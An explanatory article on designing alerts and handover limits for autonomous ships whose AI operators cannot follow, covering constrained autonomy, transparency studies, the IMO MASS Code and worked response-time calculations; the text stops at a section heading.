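# Designing warnings and handover limits for AI systems whose internal processing operators cannot easily follow

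## What does it mean to supervise an AI system whose workings cannot be followed?

In supervisory control, a machine does a job while a person, the operator (or supervisor), is responsible for watching it and taking over when needed. Chemical plants and airliners have run this way for decades. Ships, cars and medical devices increasingly do too, and in many of them the machine now includes software that its makers trained on examples instead of writing by hand. An opaque AI is a system whose internal processing the operator cannot follow well enough, or fast enough, to judge a decision by it. Opacity in this sense depends on who is looking and how long they have, so the same software may be opaque to an officer on watch and fairly clear to an engineer who goes through its logs a week later.

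### Why the operator cannot read the model

The COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, set out when a ship must give way and when it must hold course and speed, and the ship's officer can name the rule that applies. If a conventional program encoded those rules, an inspector could check it line by line against the text.

A neural network that picks out ships in a camera image has no such lines. It is a long chain of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by, called parameters, come from training, in which a procedure repeatedly runs labelled pictures through the network and adjusts the parameters until the output comes close to the labels. Nobody writes down what a ship looks like. *Frame-to-Panorama Localization and Context-Aware Sampling for Scene-Specific Ship Detection* (2026) describes a network with 20.4 million parameters, trained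 and tested on 220 marina images in which researchers had marked 4,017 vessels. The researchers left masts and railings out of the labels as too thin or ambiguous. Such choices shape what the network counts as a ship, but their effects are spread across millions of parameters, and an inspector would not find one that stands for "mast".

The numbers also don't show where the network will fail, and its scope isn't written down as a rule book's is. *NavEYE* (2026), which describes a shipborne system combining cameras, radar and AIS (the radio system by which ships broadcast their identity and position), compared several detectors and found that those trained only on a general collection of photographs did poorly on ships at sea. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes the general difficulty, which is that a model's region of competence is implicit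 in its training data.

Even a complete account of an AI system's processing would be too long for an operator to follow. The detector chosen in *NavEYE* is tiny by current standards, with 2.6 million parameters, but it performs about 6.4 billion arithmetic operations per image and processes 565 images a second. A person reading out one operation per second would need about two centuries to get through a single image.

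Shorter explanations are possible, at least for some components. The part that chooses a manoeuvre is often easier to explain than the part that recognises ships. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) used a planner that scores each candidate track by adding up seven penalties, including collision risk and deviation from the planned course. They showed four experienced marine officers brief comparisons between the planner's choice and an alternative. The comparisons helped the officers understand what the planner was trying to achieve, especially when several vessels were nearby, but could also add to their workload. The comparisons also had to appear early enough for the officers to read them before the decision. Four officers is a very small sample, and the simulation assumed perfect knowledge of where the other vessels were, so the study left out detecting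 them, which is the most opaque part of the job.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

The difficulty of supervising such systems predates neural networks. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that a computer following fully specified rules works faster and weighs more factors than a person can. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that it is following the rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. The owners installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet they ask the operator to make sure it does the job well. Learned models make supervision harder still, since there may be no written rules to consult even afterwards.

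Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mostly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. The paper explains what earlier studies, rather than a new experiment, implied for someone who watches automation all day and must occasionally take over.

Watching itself is the weak point. Vigilance studies had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. So an automatic alarm has to do the noticing, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". (An operator with several ships and a radio has more to do than the subjects of a vigilance study, so half an hour is better read as a reason not to rely on unaided watching than as a precise limit.)

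A formerly experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may also have lost skill, and may overcorrect like a beginner and be unable to tell whether the resulting swings come from the fault or from the correction. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator summoned by an alarm has no time to do this, and the alarm usually means that something unusual has already happened. The automation may even have hidden the problem by compensating for a slow drift until it no longer could.

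Bainbridge's last irony is about money. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

An operator who has lost track of what an automated system is doing may fail to detect a problem, interpret it correctly or intervene in time. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe (2023) expects it to occur in shore centres, where an operator may sit idle for a long time before one of several ships calls for help. Porathe's example of automation surprising a crew does not involve AI. On the morning of 23 March 2019, the cruise ship *Viking Sky* registered 18 alarms for low lubricating oil. The engine control room acknowledged each one, and each cleared within seconds. That afternoon, in a storm off the Norwegian coast,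 the generators began shutting down automatically to prevent damage, and at 13:58 the ship lost all power and propulsion with 1,373 people aboard. It came within about a ship's length of grounding before the engineers got generators running again. The account is based on an interim investigation report and press coverage, and Porathe presumes but cannot show that the engine crew had not realised the warnings could lead to a sudden shutdown.

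### One ship, and an operator with six

Suppose a cargo ship is crossing the open ocean at 12 knots, and its AI detects other vessels and steers to avoid them. An operator ashore watches this ship and five others from a remote operations centre (ROC), where people monitor and control ships from a distance. If another vessel four nautical miles away approaches head-on at the same speed, the gap closes at 24 knots, which leaves ten minutes before the two meet. The operator may be attending to a different ship for part of that time.

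The figure of six comes from MUNIN, a European research project that ran from 2012 to 2015 and designed a shore centre for unmanned bulk carriers. *Control centre for unmanned ships* (Rødseth, 2014), a talk given during the project, listed one operator per six vessels as an assumption. According to Porathe, who worked on MUNIN, this ratio applied to open ocean with very few ships around. Each operator would watch fewer vessels in complex waters, and probably only one during mooring.

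The project tested the idea in simulators. In *D8.8 Final Report Shore Control Centre*, MacKinnon, Man and Baldauf (2015) report results consistent with an operator having enough time to get into the loop and make an evasive manoeuvre when the other vessel was four miles away. The result for two simultaneous events was "inconclusive due to limited data analysis".

In practice, operators supervise far fewer than six vessels each. Christensen and colleagues found that remote operations centres mostly still assign one operator to one vessel, and they knew of no published demonstration that one person could reliably supervise several in realistic conditions. *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*, from the trade outlet Workboat365, describes a shore centre that supervises three vessels, but those vessels still have crews on board with whom the centre can talk.

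### The MASS Code

The main international text on such ships is the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. IMO adopted the Code in May 2026, with effect from 1 July 2026. The Code is not mandatory. Governments are invited to apply it, and its provisions use "should". It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, as the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) explains, and supplements existing treaties, chiefly SOLAS, the convention on safety of life at sea. The Code sets goals and leaves the choice of technology open, but a human master always remains responsible for the ship. Adding a second ship to an ROC approved for one may mean reviewing the approval. IMO (2026) expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, to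 enter into force on 1 January 2032.

### Terms for limits, alerts and time

The cargo ship can illustrate the remaining vocabulary. The numbers in the examples are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | Any signal that calls the operator's attention to a condition | A chime and a message: one of two radars has stopped |
| Warning | An alert about a condition that needs attention now so that it does not become an alarm | Fog is thickening and will soon blind the cameras |
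| Alarm | An alert that requires a defined action within a limited time | The AI has found no safe way past a crossing ship; the operator must choose a manoeuvre within minutes |
| Handover | The transfer of control from the automation to a human | The operator starts steering from the ROC |
| Handover limit | A defined, measurable boundary at which the automation must call the human or move to a fallback state | Another vessel is 4 nautical miles off and the AI has no avoiding course |
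| Operational design domain (ODD) | The conditions in which one automated system or function should work, by design | Camera detection: visibility above 2 nautical miles |
| Operational envelope (OE) | The capabilities and limits of the whole system, including how humans and automation divide the tasks | The ship may sail in fog if its radar works and an operator is on watch |
| Fallback state | A predefined state of tolerable risk that the system enters when it cannot stay within its OE | Holding position in open water, clear of traffic |
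| Response deadline (T_DL) | The shortest time for which the automation can keep the operation safe after alerting the operator | 8 minutes |
| Maximum response time (T_MR) | The longest time the operator will need to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act | 5 minutes, when busy with another ship |
| Constrained autonomy | Automation with defined limits that it can detect early enough to alert a human before it needs help | A ship that always gives 8 minutes' notice to an operator who needs at most 5 |

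"Warning" is the hardest of these terms to define, because IMO has defined it in two ways. Under IMO's *Code on Alerts and Indicators, 2009* (2009), a warning concerns a condition "requiring no immediate attention or action". Less than six months later, IMO's *Adoption of Performance Standards for Bridge Alert Management* (2010) defined it as a condition that requires immediate attention as a precaution, because it may become hazardous. The table follows the 2010 standard, which the MASS Code also builds on. The 2010 definition is more practical because a warning that nobody looks at cannot prevent an alarm. The 2010 standard has two further priorities. An emergency alarm signals immediate danger to life or to the ship, and a caution requires only awareness.

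ODD and OE are also easy to confuse. An ODD applies to one function, while the OE applies to the whole ship, including its people. When fog takes the cameras out of their ODD, the ship can keep operating if radar and the operator can compensate; the MASS Code calls this a degraded state. If the radar then fails too, the ship has left its OE and should enter a fallback state. Choosing that state takes care, because *Viking Sky*'s engine shutdown was also a predefined protective response, and it left the ship adrift near rocks.

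Under the MASS Code, operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and take control. This gives designers two aims when the AI is opaque and the operator may have been looking at another ship. The operator should be able to act correctly while knowing little about how the AI computes, and every failure the designers can foresee should have a response that reaches a safe state in time.

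## How much of the AI's processing does a supervisor need to understand?

There are several ways to know an AI system, and most of them do not involve its parameters. On the cargo ship, knowing the *computation* would mean being able to follow how pixels and radar echoes become a list of nearby vessels, and how that list becomes a change of course. Knowing the *behaviour* is more modest: the ship is turning 20 degrees to starboard to pass behind a tanker, and will be back on its track in twelve minutes. Knowing the *limits* means knowing where the system stops being reliable, for example that its cameras miss small wooden boats more than a mile away. (These figures are invented.)

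People often have one kind of knowledge about a system without the others. The engineer who built the detector may understand the computation well but not know how it performs in sleet. An officer who has watched the system for a year may know that it does badly in sleet without knowing why, and is probably the better person to have on watch in that weather.

### The argument for knowing limits instead of mechanisms

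The idea that an operator can manage by knowing only a system's behaviour and limits comes largely from Ørnulf Jan Rødseth of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF Ocean. His paper *Defining Ship Autonomy by Characteristic Factors* (2018) sorts ship automation into five degrees by how continuously a person must attend the controls. The two that matter most here are partial and constrained autonomy. A partially autonomous ship may be able to recognise objects and avoid collisions, but nobody has defined the limits of its abilities, so the operator has to guess how closely to watch it and may have to step in at short notice. A constrained autonomous ship may have the same abilities, but it has defined limits and calls the operator before exceeding one.

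So the two ships may run much the same software, but Rødseth thinks the difference decides whether automation saves any labour. Partial autonomy generally needs about as many people as far simpler automation, such as automatic docking, because someone has to stay close to the controls in both cases. With constrained autonomy, each operator can look after more ships.

The argument runs as follows:

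1. The designers know the system's limits, and the system can detect when it is about to exceed one.
2. The alert comes early enough for the operator to get to the controls, understand the situation and act.
3. The operator can work out the right response from the state of the world, such as where the other vessels are and how much water there is to turn in.
4. Therefore the operator can act correctly without knowing how the AI computes.

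Rødseth states the premises about detection and timing but leaves the premise about the response implicit. The argument needs that premise, since an early alert is of little use to an operator who cannot tell what to do. The premise is also plausible in ordinary cases. Once the operator has taken over, the AI's reasoning no longer affects how the ship is steered, and the operator needs a tanker's position, course and speed to decide how to pass it.

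Detection is harder to guarantee when the system contains a neural network. Rødseth accepts that deep learning makes it impossible to define in advance what a function can and cannot do, and proposes basing the limits on external conditions that people can measure, such as the weather, the size and type of object that the system must recognise, the number and distance of other ships, and how confined the water is. Testers then have fewer situations to cover, and the human handles the rarest situations. Rødseth adds that it is not yet clear how easy such limits will be to find. They are also only proxies for what the network can do. For example, a low sun on a clear evening could blind a camera even when every visibility limit is satisfied.

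In a later book chapter, *Constrained Autonomy for a Better Human–Automation Interface* (2021), Rødseth formalizes the timing premise by requiring the response deadline to be longer than the operator's maximum response time. The chapter notes that with some AI methods, nobody can say beforehand whether the software will find a usable solution or how long it will take. Such a function may have no definable response deadline, in which case it falls outside constrained autonomy and a human has to supervise it and be ready to take over. The argument therefore excludes many functions, since it covers only those whose deadline can be quantified.

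It is also unclear whether operators would do better. Rødseth thought it reasonable to believe that constrained autonomy would reduce complacency and out-of-the-loop problems, but wrote in the 2018 paper that "neither the author nor his team has examined this effect" in any relevant study. The 2021 chapter adds the hypothesis that operators will develop an appropriate level of trust in the system if it consistently alerts them in time. Operators who trust automation too little will not use it, and those who trust it too much will rely on it when they shouldn't. Rødseth leaves it to human-factors specialists to test this hypothesis.

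### When two causes produce the same manoeuvre

The premise about reading the response from the world is the easiest of the three to break. Suppose the cargo ship suddenly slows from 12 knots to 6 on a clear afternoon, while a ferry is crossing from its port side. Under the COLREGs, the ferry should keep out of the way and the cargo ship should hold its course and speed.

The AI may have detected a drifting container ahead, in which case the operator should let the ship slow down and tell the ferry. Alternatively, one of the ship's two radars may have failed, and the software has reduced speed as a precaution, although nothing is ahead, visibility is good, and the remaining radar and the cameras are working. The operator should then restore the speed, because the ferry's crew can't easily predict what a ship will do when it brakes for no visible reason. The cargo ship's track looks the same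 on a chart display in both cases, but speeding up in the first could mean hitting the container, and staying slow in the second could mean a close encounter with the ferry.

An officer on the bridge could look out of the window, but an operator ashore sees the surroundings only through the ship's sensors, which may have failed. So the premise is false as stated, at least for remote operation. It has to include the state of the ship's equipment as well as that of the world.

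This repair fits Rødseth's scheme, in which the operational envelope covers all anticipated failures. A single line on the display would be enough to separate the two cases: "Slowing: object 0.8 miles ahead, on radar and camera" or "Slowing: radar 2 lost, other sensors normal". The operator needs to know what caused the manoeuvre. An explanation of how the network turned the camera image into a detection would not change the decision.

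In a worse version of this case, sun glare leads the network to report a container that isn't there. The same error then produces both the manoeuvre and the stated cause, so the display gives the operator a false reason with no indication that it might be wrong. Trying to understand the computation would probably not help, because any such network is too large to follow in the few minutes available. Showing the camera picture next to the radar picture would help, since a container that appears in only one of them is suspicious, though a real container low in the water may well give a poor radar echo. So the operator sometimes needs the evidence behind a stated cause, in a form that a sailor can judge.

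Ecological interface design, which displays the physical constraints on a process so that people can reason about them directly, starts from a similar idea.

### What transparency experiments have found

Human-factors researchers have mostly studied this question under the name of transparency. Jose and colleagues, following Mica Endsley, call a system transparent if it shows what it perceives and what it is currently doing, and explainable if it also makes clear the objectives and decisions behind those actions. Other researchers use "transparency" for both. In either sense, the operator typically sees a planned track, a list of detected vessels or a short reason, but not the underlying computation. The experiments are therefore mainly about knowledge of the system's behaviour, and they provide little evidence on whether knowing the computation would help.

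The broadest evidence comes from a systematic review of 17 experiments in Koen van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*. When automated systems were more transparent, people who responded to their proposals or supervised them tended to perform better and have better situation awareness (they noticed what was going on, understood it and could anticipate what came next), without added mental workload. But results varied with the task, the type of system and how well designers had integrated the extra information into the main display.

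Van de Merwe then applied the idea to ships. The project began with observations and interviews of 11 navigators to find out what they need to know when avoiding collisions, followed by design workshops with five. *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (2024), by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, describes the resulting experiment, in which 34 navigators interpreted information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Transparency affected situation awareness and task performance, but not mental workload. This is useful evidence from professional navigators doing a realistic task, but they had to interpret what the system was showing, which is only part of taking over a ship in time.

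Studies in nuclear power have used more realistic equipment. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three studies of licensed operating crews in full-scope simulators, which reproduce a plant's whole control room. In two of them, the designers made local devices such as controllers, interlocks and protection systems more transparent, and the crews appeared to perform better. The third study examined software that ran procedures across the plant and had its own displays, and its results did not support transparency as clearly. An AI that navigates a ship is more like the procedure software than a valve controller, so the favourable results may not apply to it.

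The most awkward result for advocates of transparency comes from aviation. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours, on four simultaneous tasks: responding to warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a drifting circle on a target with a joystick and balancing fuel between tanks. The software estimated their workload from the combination of tasks. When the load became too high, it either took over a task by itself or suggested that the aviator hand one over. The display either showed the automation's state and reasons or gave much less information. Each aviator tried all four combinations.

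The fuller display greatly increased workload (η² = 0.35, where 0 means the display made no difference and 1 means it accounted for all the variation), although the researchers had predicted a reduction. With the sparse display, the aviators understood the situation better and better predicted how it would develop. The fuller display did not, by itself, make them trust the automation more. Having a choice about when to automate a task mattered more for trust, and it also greatly helped them keep track of what was going on. The best combination was a sparse display with voluntary transfers, which Vogl and colleagues recommend as the default, with more information available on demand or in selected phases of flight.

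The aviation result most likely differs from the review's because of competition for attention. The aviators were already doing four things and had to find time to read a fifth panel, whereas reading the display was the main task for van de Merwe's navigators. An operator ashore could be in either position. During a quiet crossing there is time to study what the AI is doing, but an operator who is handling one ship when another raises an alarm is much more like the aviators. The aviation result is limited evidence, however, because the simulation was low-fidelity and the transfers it manipulated were from human to automation, the reverse of a handover.

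A small study by Jose and colleagues suggests what kind of information is worth an operator's time. Four officers watched recorded encounters and decided whether to accept the planner's manoeuvre. In a simple encounter, one officer largely ignored the explanations because the planned track was enough. In an encounter with two oncoming vessels, three officers rejected the manoeuvre and wanted to talk to the other vessels and agree on a different one, even though it would break a COLREG rule.

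This seems to be a case of officers using knowledge of a limit. The planner weighed its seven penalties properly, as far as anyone could tell, but it could not pick up a radio and negotiate. A better account of the penalties would not have changed that. (The officers could also pause and rewind the video, which an operator with a ship under way can't do, and the researchers warn that some of the enthusiasm for explanations may have been due to novelty.)

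There is less evidence on over-reliance. In the study by Vogl and colleagues, voluntary transfers led to better-calibrated reliance, and the aviators spent less time checking on tasks they had already automated. The officers' willingness to reject a well-explained manoeuvre is also mildly reassuring, but there were only four of them, and they were likely to be more alert because they knew they were in a study of supervision. Giving operators ambiguous information about a system's reasoning can encourage complacency, with quicker decisions and worse performance.

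None of these experiments compared operators who knew a system's limits with operators who knew how it worked, the comparison most needed to test Rødseth's argument. The experiments do support showing operators what the system is doing, as long as operators have time to look.

### The case for deeper understanding

Some researchers think a supervisor needs more than this. In *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025) examine 12 articles on automation that discuss oversight. They argue that an overseer needs both causal power, the ability to intervene, and "epistemic access", enough knowledge to understand how the system operates. They see a transparent display as only a step towards oversight, which also requires expertise, authority and the ability to reverse a faulty decision. Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy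 advance* (2026), an article based on a book chapter by human-factors researchers, describes control through emergency stops and approval buttons as only symbolic if the people who have them lack the information, understanding or time to use them well.

Much of this is compatible with Rødseth. Saghafian and colleagues list four questions that users should be able to ask of an automated system: why it did one thing instead of another, when it succeeds or fails, when they can trust it, and how they can correct its errors. The second and third are about the system's limits, and the fourth is about intervention. Only the first requires anything like an account of the system's reasoning, and a short statement of the cause will often answer it. Ocean Autonomy likewise reports the view that displays should help operators recognise when automation is approaching its limits. If "understanding the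 system's operations" means this kind of knowledge, little disagreement with Rødseth remains.

Disagreement remains over failures that nobody foresaw. Rødseth assumes that designers have found the system's limits, but also leaves the rarest and possibly unforeseeable situations to the human. A list of known limits is least useful in those situations. Someone who understands the system more deeply might work out what had gone wrong, as a good mechanic can diagnose a fault that isn't in the manual.

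This objection is partly right. It helps an operator to know that a detector trained on general photographs may do poorly at sea, or that its makers left masts and railings out of the labels. Such facts suggest when to distrust the detector, even in situations no one has tested. Someone has to understand how the system was built to identify these limits, but an operator can learn them in training without being able to reconstruct the computation. Knowledge of ships and the sea probably helps more in a novel emergency. An operator facing a collision has no time to inspect a neural network the way a mechanic opens an engine to find the broken part.

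Knowing the AI's limits helps an operator least when the AI makes a mistake well inside them and raises no alert. The operator then has no reason to look, and knowing the limits may even be falsely reassuring. Understanding the AI's processing wouldn't fix this either, since an operator busy with another ship won't be checking it. Independent sensors, with software that compares their outputs, might catch such mistakes.

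### What the rules require

The MASS Code is closer to Rødseth's position in some paragraphs than in others. In paragraph 8.7.1, IMO expects operators to be able to "understand and interpret system outputs", to supervise the system and verify its decisions "as appropriate", and to intervene or override it. These expectations concern outputs, so an operator could meet them by comparing a planned track with the traffic and knowing when to doubt it. Two further provisions focus on limits. Software should have an explicit and well-defined ODD, and an autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is operating within it.

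Paragraph 10.4 goes further. Under it, software should be "transparent and explainable" throughout its working life and in all its decision-making. Read literally, this requirement would be hard to meet on any ship with a neural network in its lookout system. The next sentence gives the requirement a less demanding purpose, which is to ensure that "relevant personnel" have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, how its makers developed it and how it operates, with methods and data sources that others can audit.

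The Code does not specify who the relevant personnel are or how much understanding is appropriate. On a sensible reading, the understanding required would depend on a person's role. The developer and the approving authority would need to know the network's training method, training data and test results. The operator would need to know what the network is doing, why in broad terms, and when to stop relying on it. Paragraph 10.7, on controllability, supports this reading because it calls for operators to have accurate and timely information, indicators of task status and the means to take over. But this is an interpretation, and a strict authority could demand more.

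Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, is easier to reconcile with the argument. As Saghafian and colleagues summarise it, overseers should have access to the system's capabilities and limitations, avoid over-reliance, and be able to detect and address problems and stop or modify the system's operation. The measures should match the risks and the context of use. The summary explicitly mentions limitations but includes no requirement that overseers follow the system's computation.

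According to the National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026), an amendment has postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

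## Where should the limit for handing control to a human be set?

A handover limit has to come early enough for the operator to respond, but not so early that the ship alerts the operator too often. To be early enough, it must come while the automation can still keep the ship safe for longer than the operator may take to respond. Most of the difficulty is in working out these two times and finding boundaries that the ship can measure.

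### Automation, operator and fallback

Rødseth's 2018 paper treats every condition the ship could be in as a point in a space, with a coordinate for each relevant factor, such as visibility, traffic, position, weather and the state of each sensor. Designers mark out an automation region, where the software can do what is needed although an operator may still step in, and an operator region, where only a human can do what is needed. Any other condition belongs to the fallback space, where the ship should go into a state of tolerable risk.

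Failures that the designers anticipate don't belong in the fallback space. If the ship can sail on one radar, "one radar lost" is a condition in the automation region or the operator region, and the designers have to assign a task to it.

The trouble comes when the ship crosses from the automation region into the operator region while the operator is doing something else. Rødseth therefore requires a minimum lifetime for each operator-only state that the ship can reach from its current one:

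L(s) > T, for every operator-only state s that the ship can reach from its present state

Here L(s) is how long state s stays safe if nobody acts, and T is the time the system allows the operator before it starts a fallback.

The word "every" makes this a demanding rule. Suppose the cargo ship is passing an island in light traffic, and its AI can handle everything in view. A fast ferry might come out from behind the island and leave 20 seconds to act. If only a human can resolve that encounter, and the system allows the operator two minutes, the ship is already breaking the rule even though no ferry has appeared, so the handover limit has to be somewhere before the island.

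### The response deadline and the maximum response time

In the 2018 version, the clock starts when the ship enters the operator-only state. A later version starts it with an alert, which can go out while the automation is still coping. Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, compare the response deadline with the operator's maximum response time. Safe operation requires

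T_DL > T_MR

Both are worst cases, the shortest time for the machine and the longest for the human. If operators usually respond in 40 seconds but occasionally take four minutes, T_MR is four minutes.

Rødseth and colleagues use the two times to define separate scales for automation and human control:

| Degree | Automation | Human control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Low: T_DL is zero | None: nobody will respond |
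| 1 | Partial: T_DL is above zero, but the system cannot calculate it | Available: T_MR is above about 20 minutes |
| 2 | Constrained: the system can calculate T_DL and alert the operator in time | Discontinuous: T_MR is above about 1 minute |
| 3 | Full: T_DL is unlimited | Continuous: T_MR is about zero |

The 20 minutes are for crew members who are asleep and have to get to the control position, and the one minute is for people who are awake but doing something else. Both are approximate. A ship's place in the table can also change during a voyage. Its bridge might be empty on a calm night, with constrained automation and a crew that is merely available, and fully manned in port.

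A ship runs several automated functions at once, each with its own deadline, and the shortest is the deadline for the whole ship. If the navigation system can manage for 15 minutes but the engine cooling for only four, the operator has four minutes.

The table also helps explain why partial autonomy saves so little labour. Suppose a partially autonomous ship can manage alone for an hour 99 times out of 100, and for only 30 seconds the other time. Its average performance is excellent, but an operator who cannot tell in advance which it will be has to stay within 30 seconds of the controls. A constrained system that always gives ten minutes' notice performs worse on average but is much more useful, because the operator can do something else.

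Partial autonomy does bring a small gain. Rødseth (2018) accepts that during an automated fjord crossing in good weather, with little traffic, an operator may be away from the controls for several minutes. Officers on conventional ships similarly leave an autopilot alone on an empty sea, but they are judging the sea and the traffic, which they are trained to do. An operator who leaves an opaque AI alone also has to judge when its vision system is about to fail, usually with much less information.

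### Three conditions for constrained autonomy

Rødseth's 2021 chapter on constrained autonomy turns the inequality into three conditions:

1. Every state that the ship can reach while in constrained autonomy has a known T_DL.
2. T_DL never shrinks faster than the clock. If it is ten minutes now, it must be at least nine minutes a minute from now.
3. The system calls the operator when T_DL has fallen to T_MR.

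The condition about the clock is the hardest to meet. A fishing boat that turns towards the ship can cut the deadline from ten minutes to three, and an operator who was relying on ten will be too late. To rule this out, the designers have to calculate T_DL from the start as though the fishing boat will turn, or a radar will fail, at the worst possible moment. This gives shorter deadlines and earlier alerts. But if they assume that every vessel in sight will turn towards the ship, the system will alert the operator constantly in busy waters. Somebody therefore has to decide which turns and failures to plan for, and the inequality doesn't help with that decision.

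The condition for calling the operator leaves no margin because the two times are equal when the alert occurs. Designers should set the alert somewhat earlier.

It is easy to get the numbers wrong, and the chapter's own example seems to. It classifies encounters partly by the time left until two ships are at their closest. In the state just before the crew is needed, more than five minutes remain. Between five minutes and one, the automation is still trying to avoid the other ship, but the crew should be on its way. If nobody has taken over when one minute remains, the ship stops in the water. The crew needs ten minutes to get to the bridge, and the latest moment for the alert is the five-minute boundary. But only four minutes separate that boundary from the one-minute point. Unless the evasive manoeuvre reliably buys the other six, the boundary should be at eleven minutes or more. (Rødseth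 offers this as a simplified illustration, and changing one number repairs it.)

### Two ships closing at 27 knots

Working from distances makes it easier to track how the available time is used. The numbers here are illustrative. The cargo ship makes 12 knots and an oncoming ship makes 15, so they close at 27 knots, or 13.9 metres per second. The AI detects the other ship at 6 nautical miles, and the cargo ship must begin its turn before they are 1 nautical mile apart. Confirming the detection and alerting the operator takes 60 seconds.

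- The distance available is 6 − 1 = 5 nautical miles, or 9,260 metres.
- The ships cover it in about 667 seconds.
- Subtracting 60 seconds for the alert leaves a T_DL of about 607 seconds, just over ten minutes.

This is plenty for an operator who is awake and needs one minute, but only half of what a sleeping operator needs.

The last nautical mile is not spare time. The ships cover it in 133 seconds, during which the turn has to take effect. T_MR ends when the operator is *ready* to act, so the time for the manoeuvre is not part of T_MR, and the designers have to allow for it separately. The whole budget is:

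time from detection to collision > alerting time + T_MR + manoeuvring time

With 800 seconds from detection to collision, 60 for the alert and 133 for the manoeuvre, the deadline T_DL is 607 seconds, and T_MR has to be less than that. A designer who measured the deadline up to the moment of collision would get 740 seconds and leave no time for the manoeuvre. If the ship is heavily loaded and needs four minutes to get clear, T_DL drops to 500 seconds.

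It also matters when each time starts. Fjørtoft and Rødseth, in *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer* (2020), measure T_DL from the moment the automation detects a potential problem, which would make it 667 seconds here, but they measure T_MR from the moment it warns the operator. If the warning comes a minute after detection, a designer has to subtract that minute from T_DL before comparing the two.

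Their figures for operators also differ from those of Rødseth and colleagues. The table applies both sets to the same encounter:

| Operator | T_MR | Detection distance needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Awake, on another task (Rødseth and colleagues) | 1 minute | 1.90 nautical miles |
| In an ROC, on another task (Fjørtoft and Rødseth) | up to 2 minutes | 2.35 nautical miles |
| Elsewhere, possibly asleep (Fjørtoft and Rødseth) | up to 10 minutes | 5.95 nautical miles |
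| Asleep (Rødseth and colleagues) | 20 minutes | 10.45 nautical miles |

With detection at 6 nautical miles, one estimate is that someone who might be asleep would be ready seven seconds before the deadline, while the other is that a sleeper would be nearly ten minutes late. Both papers describe their figures as indicative, and they share an author. A handover limit is reliable only if the T_MR used to set it is accurate, so designers need measured response times for their own operators and control rooms.

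Slowing the cargo ship would not give an operator who needs 20 minutes enough time to take over. The closing speed would have to fall to about 14.3 knots, but the oncoming ship alone is travelling at 15, so even stopping completely would not be enough. The cargo ship would need to detect other ships from further away or have someone awake.

Slowing down is more useful when the shortfall is small. If the cargo ship could drop from 12 knots to 6 at the moment of the alert, T_DL would grow from 607 seconds to 780. A real ship loses speed gradually, so it would gain less time. Christensen and colleagues propose using the interval between alert and override in a similar way. Their system suggests one cautious manoeuvre to gain time, or none if it finds no suitable one, and the operator can override it immediately. The manoeuvre still has to suit the encounter, because unexpected braking can confuse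 a vessel that is supposed to give way.

### From seconds to things a ship can measure

No instrument on a ship measures T_DL directly, but instruments can measure the quantities that T_DL and T_MR depend on. The designers can then use the inequality to derive a limit for each of these quantities.

In the 27-knot encounter, an operator who needs five minutes can take over in time only if the other vessel is detected at 3.7 nautical miles or more. If the ship relies on cameras to recognise other vessels, it should alert the operator before visibility falls to that distance. Losing a radar can also reduce the detection distance. A drop from 6 nautical miles to 4 would cut T_DL from 607 seconds to 340, leaving this operator only 40 seconds to spare.

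The quality of the communication link affects how quickly the alert arrives. In the original encounter, the five-minute operator has 307 seconds to spare, so a longer link outage at the moment of detection would use up the whole margin. Heavier traffic is worse because it affects both sides of the inequality. The AI has fewer safe courses to choose from, and the operator needs longer to understand the situation.

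Fjørtoft and Rødseth sketch a scheme of this kind for a ship following a planned track. It has three operating states, which depend on visibility, the expected closest distance to another ship and the time until the ships reach it. A camera can help estimate visibility, while radar or lidar, supplemented by AIS, can supply the distance and time. Sensors along the fairway might also contribute. If conditions fall outside all three states, the fallback is a full stop.

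The MASS Code suggests similar quantities. IMO's framework for describing a ship's operation lists wind speed, sea state, visibility, water depth, daylight, communication coverage and delay, and traffic density. Its example for traffic density is no more than "X" ships within six nautical miles, with the designer left to set X. The Code also calls for an alert when a system critical to the ship's operation exceeds its ODD or is about to. The earlier alert is important because one at the boundary itself may leave no time to respond. Detecting that a system is approaching its limit is a separate problem, and it is harder to do for a neural network than for wind speed, which a gauge can measure.

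The same ship may need different limits at different times of day, because T_MR changes when people go to bed. Rødseth's 2021 chapter suggests reusing one set of states with T_MR as a parameter, so that the limits tighten at night. This would matter a lot for projects like the one Ugé and Hochgeschurz describe in *Learning to Swim*, which aims to leave the bridge without a watch for eight hours while the crew remains on board. If the crew sleeps during those hours, the last rows of the table would apply rather than the first.

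### Why ships need more than an ODD

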